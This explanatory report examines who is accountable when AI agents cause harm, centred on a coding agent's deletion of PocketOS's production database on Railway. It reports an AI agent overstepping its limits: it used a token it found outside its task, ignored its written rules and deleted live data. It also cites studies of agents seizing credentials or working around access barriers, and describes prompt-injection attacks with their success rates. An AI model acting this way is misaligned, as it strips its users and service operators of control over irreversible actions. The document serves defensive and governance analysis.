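# Who is accountable when the environment, not the model, must keep an AI agent safe

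## What does it mean for the environment to keep an AI agent safe?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, websites or other software to reach a goal. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books a flight to New York, rather than just listing flights as a chatbot would. The traveller names a destination, a weekend and a budget, and the agent queries the booking services, narrows the options and completes the purchase with no further help. Nearly all the systems it uses belong to other parties, such as the travel company that runs the booking site and the bank that handles the payment, which may have had no part in building the agent.

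The environment consists of the sites, services, tools and files that an agent reads or acts on outside the model and its surrounding software. It keeps an agent safe when something in it prevents or undoes harm even though the model has chosen badly. For example, a bank can cap daily transfers, and a storage service can hold deleted files for thirty days before erasing them. But the people who could build such protections are often not those who built the agent or set it to work, which raises the question of who should be accountable when a protection is missing.

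### The loop and the parties around it

An agent works in a loop. Anthropic's policy paper *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks Claude, the company's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. The model reads the request and the photographed receipts, then picks an action, such as submitting a hotel charge. Software around the model passes that action to the employer's expense system, which accepts or rejects it. The software returns the result to the model as text, and the model picks its next action. This repeats until the task is done or the model needs an answer from the user.

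In Anthropic's example, a hotel charge exceeds a nightly cap and the submission fails. Claude, which does not know what the cap is, may then ask whether to look up the expense policy. The cap is a simple example of an environment-side safeguard, a protection that the service operator builds and that works whatever the model decides, even if the model does not know the rule or agree with it.

Several parties stand around this loop:

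- The model developer trains the underlying model.
- The agent provider builds the model into a product that can act. Anthropic is both here, since the product in the example, Claude Cowork, is its own.
- The deployer is the business or person who sets the agent to work and gives it access, in this case the employee and the employer.
- The service operator runs whatever the agent uses, here the expense system.
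- Outsiders may be hurt without having chosen any of this, like a colleague whose bank details sit in the same system.

The software between the model and the service is called the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the scaffold through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself, and distinguishes it from the environment, or "task world". Anthropic, however, counts the product in which an agent runs as part of the agent's environment. The narrower definition of environment is better for questions of accountability because it separates the agent provider's work from the service operator's.

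Model-side protection covers what developers and providers do to make the model choose well. They train it, teach it to refuse certain requests, and write system prompts, which are standing instructions the model receives before the user's own. For example, a system prompt might tell the model never to file an expense until the user confirms it. The model will usually comply, but the nightly cap applies whether or not it does.

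Some protections are harder to classify. If the agent provider's product locks the submit button until the user clicks "approve", the lock works whatever the model decides. But the expense company did not build the lock and cannot rely on other agents having one. Conversely, Google's guidance for website builders (Chrome for Developers, 2026) recommends that a site label actions such as money transfers as consequential, so that the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm. The label protects users only if the agent or browser acts on it.

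Both companies say that model-side protection is not enough. Chrome for Developers says it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside of a large language model", and Anthropic says that even its layered defences "are not a guarantee" and that security depends on every party's choices. Both also sell models, so they benefit from saying that others must share the work. That is a reason to look at the evidence available from other sources.

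### Three kinds of harm

Sometimes an agent misreads the user's wishes or picks the wrong folder, then sends a well-formed request with a valid credential, and the service carries it out. The best-known example is a coding agent's deletion of the database of a company called PocketOS. This can happen without an attack, and the service may have worked exactly as its operator designed it. The dispute is then about whether the operator should design for mistakes by its customers' software, by making deletions reversible or limiting what a credential can do, or whether it is enough to carry out a paying customer's valid instructions.

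In other cases content on the service misleads the agent, usually through prompt injection, which is text in a page, message or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that searches a user's inbox and finds an email with instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A vulnerable model might do it. According to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing agents that browse, agents in real use have given away their users' card numbers and one-time login codes after reading Reddit threads that contained hidden instructions.

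It is much less obvious here what the service operator did wrong. A stranger wrote the text, and it may be harmless to every human visitor. The operator may not even know it is there, because on about half of websites, the outside companies whose content the site includes load more content from other companies. The same paper proposes INTACT, a system that sits between the page and the agent and stops any page element from leading the agent beyond that element's purpose. Under this rule, the agent can read a comment, but the comment cannot lead it to open the user's mailbox. The paper acknowledges that a page does not contain the user's intentions, so INTACT has to ask the user when a task really does require, say, a third party's booking widget.

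The agent can also harm the service or its other users. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) reports an experiment on one version of this, in which someone exploits a website's security flaws through an agent instead of directly. The researchers tried three commercial agents and three designs for the interface between agent and site. Although its makers train it not to follow harmful instructions, the agent in the reference set-up blocked none of the attacks that the interface let through, and in one case it supplied missing steps. Across the configurations, the share of exploits that still worked varied between 39% and 95% depending on the interface, while changing the agent moved it by at most 4.5 percentage points.

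The companies' own statements cannot provide this sort of evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. For this harm, the interface mattered far more than the choice of agent. Three commercial agents are a small sample, though, and a differently trained model might refuse more. Some of the interfaces that blocked more attacks also blocked legitimate uses.

An agent can also do damage when nobody asked it to attack a real target. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to third parties' real systems. The company found three of them after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed the fourth, which turned up in August. In cases like these the operator of the service is the injured party, so the question becomes what the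 operator is owed and whether its own weak defences should count against it.

A single incident can combine these harms. For example, a planted comment might lead an agent to delete its user's files. The operator would then face separate questions about the comment and the deletion.

### Accountability, liability and duties set in advance

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder from a storage service that erases files immediately and permanently. The owner of the files might want an explanation and a repair, or money. A legislator might want a rule that would have prevented the loss. People tend to call all of this "responsibility", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that they often confuse responsibility with liability.

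Being accountable means having to explain what happened and put it right. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) builds on a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. The forum might be a regulator, the injured customers or a journalist. Any real arrangement must settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not be the one that directly caused the harm. A society may choose a party because that party can explain events or has the means to pay. A service operator that holds the record of an agent's requests is an obvious candidate because it can explain what happened.

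Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, sets out two main standards. Under negligence, the injured person must generally show that a lack of reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, which usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities, the liable party pays even if it was careful.

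Accountability and liability can each exist without the other. The storage company might publish a frank account of the deletion and help rebuild the folder, while its terms of service exempt it from paying compensation. Cooper and colleagues call that exemption "ownership without liability", one of four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of their paper, described in a 1996 essay. An insurer might also pay the customer in full without anyone explaining why the deletion could not be undone.

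A duty set in advance applies before anything goes wrong. Interface gives the example of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised before they may use the roads. A similar regulation could require the storage service to keep deleted files for a fixed period. A regulator could then penalise a breach even if no customer had lost anything. A negligence claim, by contrast, requires someone to have been harmed, and a court must decide afterwards what a careful operator would have done.

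Agents make this harder because so many parties contribute to a single outcome. This is the problem of "many hands", another of Nissenbaum's four barriers. Writers on agent liability have mostly considered parties on the agent's side. Interface divides everyone into developers and users, where "developer" includes anyone who builds the model, supplies the scaffolding or otherwise shapes the agent's functions. The company that runs the storage service fits in neither group. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish model providers, agent providers, and platforms, and suggest that platforms could carry some liability depending on how much control they exercise. However, these platforms are places where people deploy and combine agents, not websites that an agent merely visits.

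Governments have begun to divide up the roles too. Singapore launched a model governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. The updated version distinguishes the responsibilities of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### The proposal to rebuild services for agents

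In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (June 2025), Lù, Kamath and colleagues made the clearest early argument that services themselves should change.

They are researchers at McGill University and the Mila institute. Their position paper offers no prototype because they think the design should come from many groups working together.

They complain that agents have to use websites made for people. An agent can look at screenshots, which don't show what is inside closed menus, or it can read the page's underlying code, which is complete but can exceed a million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process and developers pay for. At two dollars per million tokens, a twenty-step task that reads this much code at each step would cost about 40 dollars. The alternative is to use the programming interface behind the page, but this creates a safety problem because an agent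 holding a key with high privileges can bypass password prompts and two-factor authentication. A service may therefore be reasonably safe for a person using the website but unsafe for that person's agent.

Lù and colleagues propose an agentic web interface, a separate interface that a site would design for agents to navigate. It might permit more actions than the site's programming interface but fewer than a human visitor can take. Their six principles are that it should be standardized, human-centric, safe, efficient in how it represents a page, efficient to host, and easy for developers to adopt.

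They use "safe" to mean that the interface should have defences against malicious agents, malicious content and catastrophic failures mid-task. These correspond closely to harm to the service, misleading content and executed errors, so under this principle a single interface has to deal with all three. Their suggestions include access rules written specially for agents, restricted access to card details, and explicit user confirmation before a destructive action such as deleting an account. They also suggest queues that cap how many agents can use a site at once, since heavy agent traffic can slow it down for everyone else.

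*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents VOIX, a system in which a website adds elements to its pages that list the actions an agent may take and the information it may see. The paper calls VOIX the first concrete implementation of this idea. It argues that a bank needs different approval steps from a news site, and that the people who maintain a site understand those needs better than an outside agent provider does. In a three-day hackathon, 16 developers built working applications with VOIX. This shows that developers can learn the system quickly, but the test did not measure whether agents caused less harm. The paper also describes a "contract" between site and agent, which is a machine-readable list of permitted actions, not a promise to compensate anyone.

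A similar scheme, WebMCP, is further along in everyday use. It lets a site offer structured tools to agents in the browser. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare are putting it into live products. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) explains that it is still a draft from a community group, not a web standard. Site owners choose whether to adopt it, and the group is still discussing how users should give consent.

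Lù and colleagues write that website developers "will ultimately implement, deploy and maintain" the new interfaces. They expect some site owners to want the interfaces because they would make agent traffic easier to manage, and they think coding agents could make the work cheaper. They do not say who must pay if an owner sees no benefit, or who is accountable to a user who loses an account because the site never built the confirmation step.

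## Who was at fault when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database?

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the software's database and its backups with one request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The model developer, agent provider, deployer and service operator were four different companies, so we can compare what each could have done.

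### What the agent did

Most of what the public knows about the deletion comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system where mistakes should do no harm, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk where Railway keeps a customer's data.

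To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that a program sends instead of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's programming interface also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent the delete command with the volume's identifier, and Railway carried it out. It all took nine seconds, according to Crane. The volume held production data, the live records of PocketOS's customers.

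When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true. But Crane reports that the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own, so the written rules were in place and did not stop the request.

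Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. According to Crane, the chief executive replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so its customers could work again, but without the last three months of records. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The deletion therefore caused disruption and extra work, but no permanent loss of records.

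### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Railway published its side in a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway accepts the sequence of events, but its account differs from Crane's on tokens and backups.

Crane wrote that customers could not limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with full administrator rights. Abdelwahab answered that customers could choose a token for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, a project token works in only one environment of one project, so Crane was wrong about environments. But he was right about operations, because none of the tokens that a customer can create in the dashboard is limited by action, and so no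 token can be restricted to changing domains. The missing limit on operations may have mattered more for PocketOS, since a project token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the production volume.

The two accounts of the backups are easier to reconcile. Crane complained that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, and he quoted a warning, still in Railway's *Backups* documentation, that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" off-site for every customer, and that the agent's request had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The recovery suggests he was right that another copy existed. But Railway kept those copies for events like hardware failures, and for more than a day it could not tell Crane whether it could get the data back, so a customer could hardly have relied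 on them.

Crane and Abdelwahab barely disagree about the screen where customers create tokens. Crane says it gave no warning of how much the token could do. Abdelwahab concedes that it did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. A user could easily make the mistake of selecting "No workspace", which creates the broadest token, according to the current documentation.

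Railway had reason to know about this. In its January 2026 release notes, it described users creating tokens by hand and having to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". Roughly two years before the incident, a customer called pascal asked on Railway's support forum for a scoped token, which permits only named actions on named resources. He or she was told to feel free to use an account token.

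### The dashboard already had a delay

Railway had solved much of the problem for people who deleted a volume by clicking a button. In August 2025, Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced that customers could restore a volume within 48 hours of deleting it. One reason Railway gave was that a user might have "selected the wrong environment", which is close to what the agent did eight months later.

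An earlier post by Abdelwahab, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the dashboard's other protections. Only administrators could make destructive changes, and they had to pass a second login check if their account used one. Railway then emailed the administrators so they could cancel the change. The post also includes some of the code, which deletes a volume immediately unless the request specifies a delay.

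The programming interface had no such delay. Abdelwahab says this is because it had always carried out any authenticated request, and customers' automated scripts relied on that. This is a good reason not to make scripts wait for a person to confirm a deletion, but a much weaker reason to erase the data at once, since a script can receive its usual reply while the data stays in storage for two more days.

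Within about a week, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface. It announced the change in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, and said that the PocketOS incident had prompted it. Railway also delayed deletion of the backups.

The change does not cover volumes that are wiped rather than deleted, so an agent that emptied a volume might still cause a permanent loss. In *Production Data Loss* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked for help after accidentally replacing a database volume on 7 May. The reply was that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" for a volume that had been wiped.

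### Would the agent simply have answered "yes"?

Crane made five demands of companies that market connections for agents:

- Destructive operations should need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete.
- Customers should be able to limit tokens by operation, environment and resource.
- Backups should sit apart from the data they protect.
- Providers should publish how quickly they will recover lost data.
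- Something other than the model's instructions should enforce safety.

A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected to the demand for a confirmation step. The commenter wrote that the agent would have answered "Yes" to an "Are you sure?" prompt from Railway's interface, and would have looked up how to send a second request if the interface had required one.

A bare yes-or-no question probably would not have stopped the agent, since it had already gone looking for a token. But a confirmation can also give the agent information. Another commenter had built interfaces that answer a dangerous request with a list of what it would delete and a one-time code, which the caller must send back to go ahead. An agent can complete that step too, but if this one really believed it was deleting a staging volume, a reply that named the production database might have corrected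 the mistake.

A confirmation step can stop an agent only if it relies on something the agent does not control, such as a prompt on the administrator's phone. Crane's suggestions include typing the volume's name, which any agent can do, and confirming by email, which works only if the agent cannot read the mailbox. Railway's two-factor authentication would have met this condition, but it did not cover requests made through the API. When Railway let administrators make two-factor authentication compulsory in January 2026, it noted that API tokens were unaffected.

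These confirmations take time, and people get tired of them. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who switched off their coding agents' approval requests because the interruptions slowed them down, even though the agents could access credentials for production databases. Two of the agents later deleted production tables. This did no harm because the tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them. People would probably become just as impatient with a service that asked them to approve every deletion. It makes more sense to ask only about large, rare deletions, such as deleting a production volume.

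The commenter who raised the objection thought the real problem was privilege. If the agent's token cannot delete volumes, the agent cannot delete them even if it decides to. That is true unless the agent finds a stronger token. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, planted an administrator's credential in a database and gave agents restricted access to it. Agents used the credential in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had blocked something they tried to do, but one model used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the credential.

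Delay and undo do not depend on what the agent answers or which token it holds, but somebody has to notice the mistake in time. Crane noticed within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left him almost two days to cancel the deletion. Kaya and colleagues also used a script to run a fixed set of mistakes on four database systems. The minimum backup set-up that each vendor recommends undid every loss of the records they were tracking, and because the test used no model, this result does not depend on one. The rates from their agent tests are weak evidence about Opus 4.6, because those agents ran on small models and worked inside databases, not on a hosting platform.

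An agent must also be unable to override the undo period. The deletion process in Abdelwahab's earlier post accepts a signal that overrides the delay. If an agent's token could send that signal, the agent could delete the data with no chance to undo it.

### What each party could have changed

None of the companies has published what its safeguards would have cost, so the last column of this table is a rough judgement.

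| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have known | The most useful single change | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model developer | The model's training and release | Opus 4.6 sometimes used credentials that nobody had given it | Train the model to ask before using a credential it finds | More training and testing, and more interruptions for users |
| Cursor, agent provider | Which commands the agent could run without approval | Its agents had broken through restrictions before | Hold any command that deletes something on an outside service until a person approves | Engineering work and slower sessions |
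| PocketOS, deployer | Where it kept the token, and its own backups | Railway's documentation warned that backups disappear with a wiped volume | Copy the database to another provider every day | A scheduled job and some storage |
| Railway, service operator | What a token could do, and whether deletion was immediate | Customers sometimes delete the wrong volume | Apply the dashboard's 48-hour delay to the programming interface | About a week's work, and two days' storage for each deleted volume |

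Anthropic could not have known about PocketOS's token, but it knew about this kind of behaviour. Its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanies a new model, noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" but concluded that this did not affect the decision to release the model. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another Anthropic report, which says that when staff tried the model internally, it showed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", much as the agent at PocketOS did.

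Anthropic could have made the deletion less likely with better training, but it could not have promised PocketOS that it would never happen. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from a test of destructive actions in production systems. Failures fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In a harder test, where testers wrote the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

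Cursor's share of the blame depends on whether the agent was in plan mode, which outsiders cannot check. Crane wrote on X that it was. By his account, Cursor markets plan mode as read-only until the user approves. If both claims are true, Cursor's product did something Cursor had told customers it would not do, and Cursor was clearly at fault. But in his long account of the incident, Crane did not mention that the agent was in this mode, though he did mention that a Cursor employee had acknowledged a "critical bug" in the mode's restrictions in December 2025. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Cursor's logs would presumably show which mode the agent was in.

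Most of the Hacker News commenters blamed Crane. They pointed out that PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could read it, had not checked what the token could do, and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. The missing copy is the most serious of these, because an employee who deleted the wrong volume would have caused the same loss. A daily copy elsewhere would have limited the loss to one day's records. Crane does not accept blame for any of this in his account. In his defence, Railway sold a feature called "backups", and a small business might reasonably expect backups to survive the deletion of the original. Railway now states plainly in its documentation that its backups do not protect against deleting the volume, and tells customers to make separate copies.

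Railway had the easiest effective remedy and had already built it. Its change protected every customer at once, whereas PocketOS's precaution would have protected only PocketOS. Railway also had warning from two earlier cases that Kaya and colleagues describe. Coding agents deleted production databases at SaaStr in July 2025 and at DataTalks.Club in February 2026, and the data was recovered only through the hosting provider. And Railway was encouraging the use of agents, since its release list shows that it launched a remote connection for them on 17 April, a week before the deletion.

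Railway can fairly reply that the request was valid and came from its customer's own software. That is a good answer to the charge that it should have recognised the deletion as a mistake, but it does not explain why the deletion was irreversible. Railway already gave customers who made this mistake in the dashboard two days to undo it.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also finds failures on both sides. It gives the incident its lowest score for control because the agent could access a token with broad permissions and Railway let one request delete the data and its backups together. On the public evidence, PocketOS and Railway share most of the fault. PocketOS should have kept another copy of the data, and Railway should not have made the deletion final. If the plan mode claim is true, Cursor shares that fault.

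### Who bore the losses

The rental firms had not chosen Cursor, Claude or Railway. On the Saturday morning after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from PocketOS's restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

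PocketOS lost working time and probably some of its customers' trust. Railway had to recover the data and face bad publicity. There is no sign that Cursor or Anthropic lost anything. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Cursor, its maker Anysphere and Anthropic as the developers of the system, and PocketOS and Crane as its deployers. Railway fits neither category, although it restored the data and changed its service.

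Crane wrote in his first account that he had contacted lawyers. After the recovery, he wrote that he had always loved Railway's service and proposed working together to improve its tools. No lawsuit or settlement appears to have become public by December 2026. Leung and colleagues found no public sign of an insurance claim. They note that an insurer that paid one might try to recover the money from vendors such as Cursor or Railway, if their contracts allowed it. Whether PocketOS owed the rental firms anything would depend partly on its contracts with them.

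## Why can the model developer not guarantee safety alone?

Training alone could not have ruled out the deletion at PocketOS. Even a model that has every fact it needs will sometimes do the wrong thing. A model may also lack facts that determine what an action will do, such as whether anyone can reverse it, and can then cause harm while following all its rules. Developers can keep working on reliability, but some of these facts are available only to the service, so developers cannot supply them.

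### Instructions and data arrive together

Ordinary software can keep instructions separate from data. When a booking site looks up a customer, it can send the database a fixed command and pass the customer's name separately. If someone types a command into the name box, the database searches for a customer with that name instead of running the command.

A language model has no separate channel for trusted instructions. It typically receives the provider's instructions together with untrusted outside content, as Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research explain in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). All of it reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. The provider can put markers around the outside content, and the developer can train the model to treat anything between them as untrusted. But this training relies on examples, and an unusual enough page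 may get past it. Written safety rules are also just text for the model to process, and nothing forces it to follow them, which is why the agent at PocketOS could ignore them.

The IBM team attacked an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and proposed fixes. Anyone who could file a report could plant instructions in it. The researchers hid theirs inside a link with no visible text, so a programmer reviewing the report saw blank space while the assistant read the instructions. The assistant's builders had assumed that a programmer who called on it consented to whatever it then did. The tests show why a human reviewer may miss hidden instructions, but they are poor evidence of how often a current model would obey them, because they took place in 2025 and the assistant ran on open-source models.

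### How often the attacks work

Developers now publish success rates for attacks hidden in outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from two tests. An automated attacker called GPT-Red generated the attacks for OpenAI's own test. The other test used 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan had selected from its contests earlier in the year. Contestants try to break AI agents, and the latest contest has $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's result for another model in the same family, and VentureBeat has reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February system card.

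"Safeguards" in this table are protections the developer adds around the model. Where attackers had several attempts, the figure is the chance that at least one worked.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
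| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own test | 1 | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own test | 1 | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own test | 1 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's selected attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
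| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but failed against most of them in another, so a single figure for the model's resistance to attack would mean little. Results also depend on the attacker. In OpenAI's tests on an older model, GPT-5.1, attacks by GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and attacks by human testers in 13%.

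There are reasons to think that both Astra figures are too low. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its models as well as to test them, so Astra had practised against this kind of attacker. Gray Swan had collected its attacks months before Astra's release, which means nobody had adapted them to Astra's particular weaknesses. The security vendor behind PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on longer office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4. (PromptArmor does have a commercial interest in finding them.)

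However, these rates measure how often attacks succeed, and most pages an agent reads contain no attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* rightly warns against treating the rates as the probability of a real breach.

Agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI gave Astra tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Even with a policy on when to ask the user first, Astra caused an unintended outcome 3.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It made no destructive errors, but its rate of unauthorized transactions was 4.3%. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so errors should be less frequent in everyday work.

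### Small failure rates over many actions

If an agent fails on average once in every 10,000 actions, and the failures are independent, it has about a 1% chance of failing at least once in 100 actions and about a 63% chance in 10,000. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of actions.

The same formula works for attacks. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, an agent that met 100 attacks would have a 19% chance of falling for at least one, and one that met 1,000 would have an 88% chance. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, the chance would be 95% after only 100 attacks.

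However, failures are not independent in practice, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. Attackers succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts, from which the formula predicts a success rate of 86% within ten attempts and almost 100% within 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Some scenarios apparently resist every attempt while others fail quickly, so the formula can greatly overstate the danger to one user who does the same safe task every day.

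If a developer's customers together run a million actions a day and one in 10,000 fails, there will be 100 failures a day on average, even if the failures cluster. Most might be trivial, like a receipt in the wrong folder. The harm the worst one does depends largely on what the service lets a single request do.

### Can anyone solve it completely?

Google and Anthropic, as noted earlier, offer no guarantee of safety. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance is to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds, rather than rely on recognising every malicious input. Penligent reads NIST, the US standards agency, as taking the same position in its account of large-scale attacks on agents.

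Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a survey of agent security in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*. They want model providers and agent builders to share the work, with the builders adding checks outside the model for when it fails. They call this "building resilient systems around imperfect models".

The problem may not be permanent, because someone may design a model that separates instructions from data. But good test results alone would not show that they had succeeded. In one test, OpenAI found that Astra never tried to get around a block on its commands, but cautioned that this did not establish how the model would behave elsewhere.

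### What only the service knows

Even a model that never obeyed a planted instruction and never broke a rule would need to know what its actions would do. The agent at PocketOS guessed that it was deleting a test copy. Railway's systems held the information that would have corrected the guess.

A service's operator knows which records are live, which are copies, and how long it keeps deleted files, if at all. It may also know what other customers depend on. For example, a folder that looks abandoned to its owner might supply the price list on another company's website. The model developer has none of this information when it trains the model, and it cannot collect it from every service an agent might visit.

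Staufer, Feng and colleagues describe the problem in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents. Browser agents work on sites whose owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer, and the two sides have no mechanism for agreeing on terms. Every company in the survey has limited control over what happens when its agent uses an outside tool. Testing is also hard, because the damage an agent can do depends on the tools and permissions it has in a particular job. OpenAI made sure that each task in its workplace test had a safe way to finish, but it can't make a real service provide one.

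A careful agent can often get the information it needs by reading the documentation, checking which environment a volume belongs to, or asking the user. Railway's documentation, for example, warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. An agent that didn't check the documentation has a reliability problem, which better training may fix.

But the reply only works for facts the service makes available. PocketOS could not see Railway's off-site copies, for instance. A service often should not reveal what its other customers are doing. Something that was true when the agent checked may also have changed by the time it acts. In these cases, the operator has to give the agent the fact or build the protection itself.

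### The case for relying on better models

A few well-funded companies develop the leading models, while there may be millions of service operators, many of them small businesses with no security staff. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. When one of these companies improves its model, it protects the people who use that model on every site at once, including sites whose owners have never heard of prompt injection.

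The improvement is also fast. On OpenAI's own test, Astra's failure rate is about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, and by September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 called that model the company's most robust so far on that benchmark. In coding tests that gave adaptive attackers 200 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026).

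Models are also getting better at stopping when they should. OpenAI tested how they respond to a barrier such as an "access denied" error, which is roughly how the trouble at PocketOS began. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes and OpenAI had switched off its external safeguards, but 19% is still a high rate.

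All this is a strong argument for expecting developers to do the safety work and keep publishing the results, even though their models will never be perfect. It is a much weaker argument for leaving safety entirely to them, partly because the improvements do not reach everyone. GPT-6 Sol fails OpenAI's test almost fourteen times as often as Astra, and is only slightly better than the previous generation's Luna, which failed 2.94% of the time. A site usually cannot tell which model is visiting. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents publish stable details that a site could use to recognise them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

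Depending on three families of models is also risky. If a new version is worse at resisting some attack, the weakness spreads to every site as quickly as an improvement would.

### What agent providers pass on

Most people get a model through an agent provider, which decides which tools the agent can use and when it must stop to ask for approval. Those choices affect whether the developer's safety measures work. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight aspects of safety for each of the 30 agents they studied, such as whether the agent runs in an isolated environment and whether outsiders have tested it. They found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

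A company with an empty entry may still have acted, because the researchers used public documents and only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments when asked for corrections. The survey also stops at the end of 2025. Still, a customer choosing an agent would have had the same public documents to rely on.

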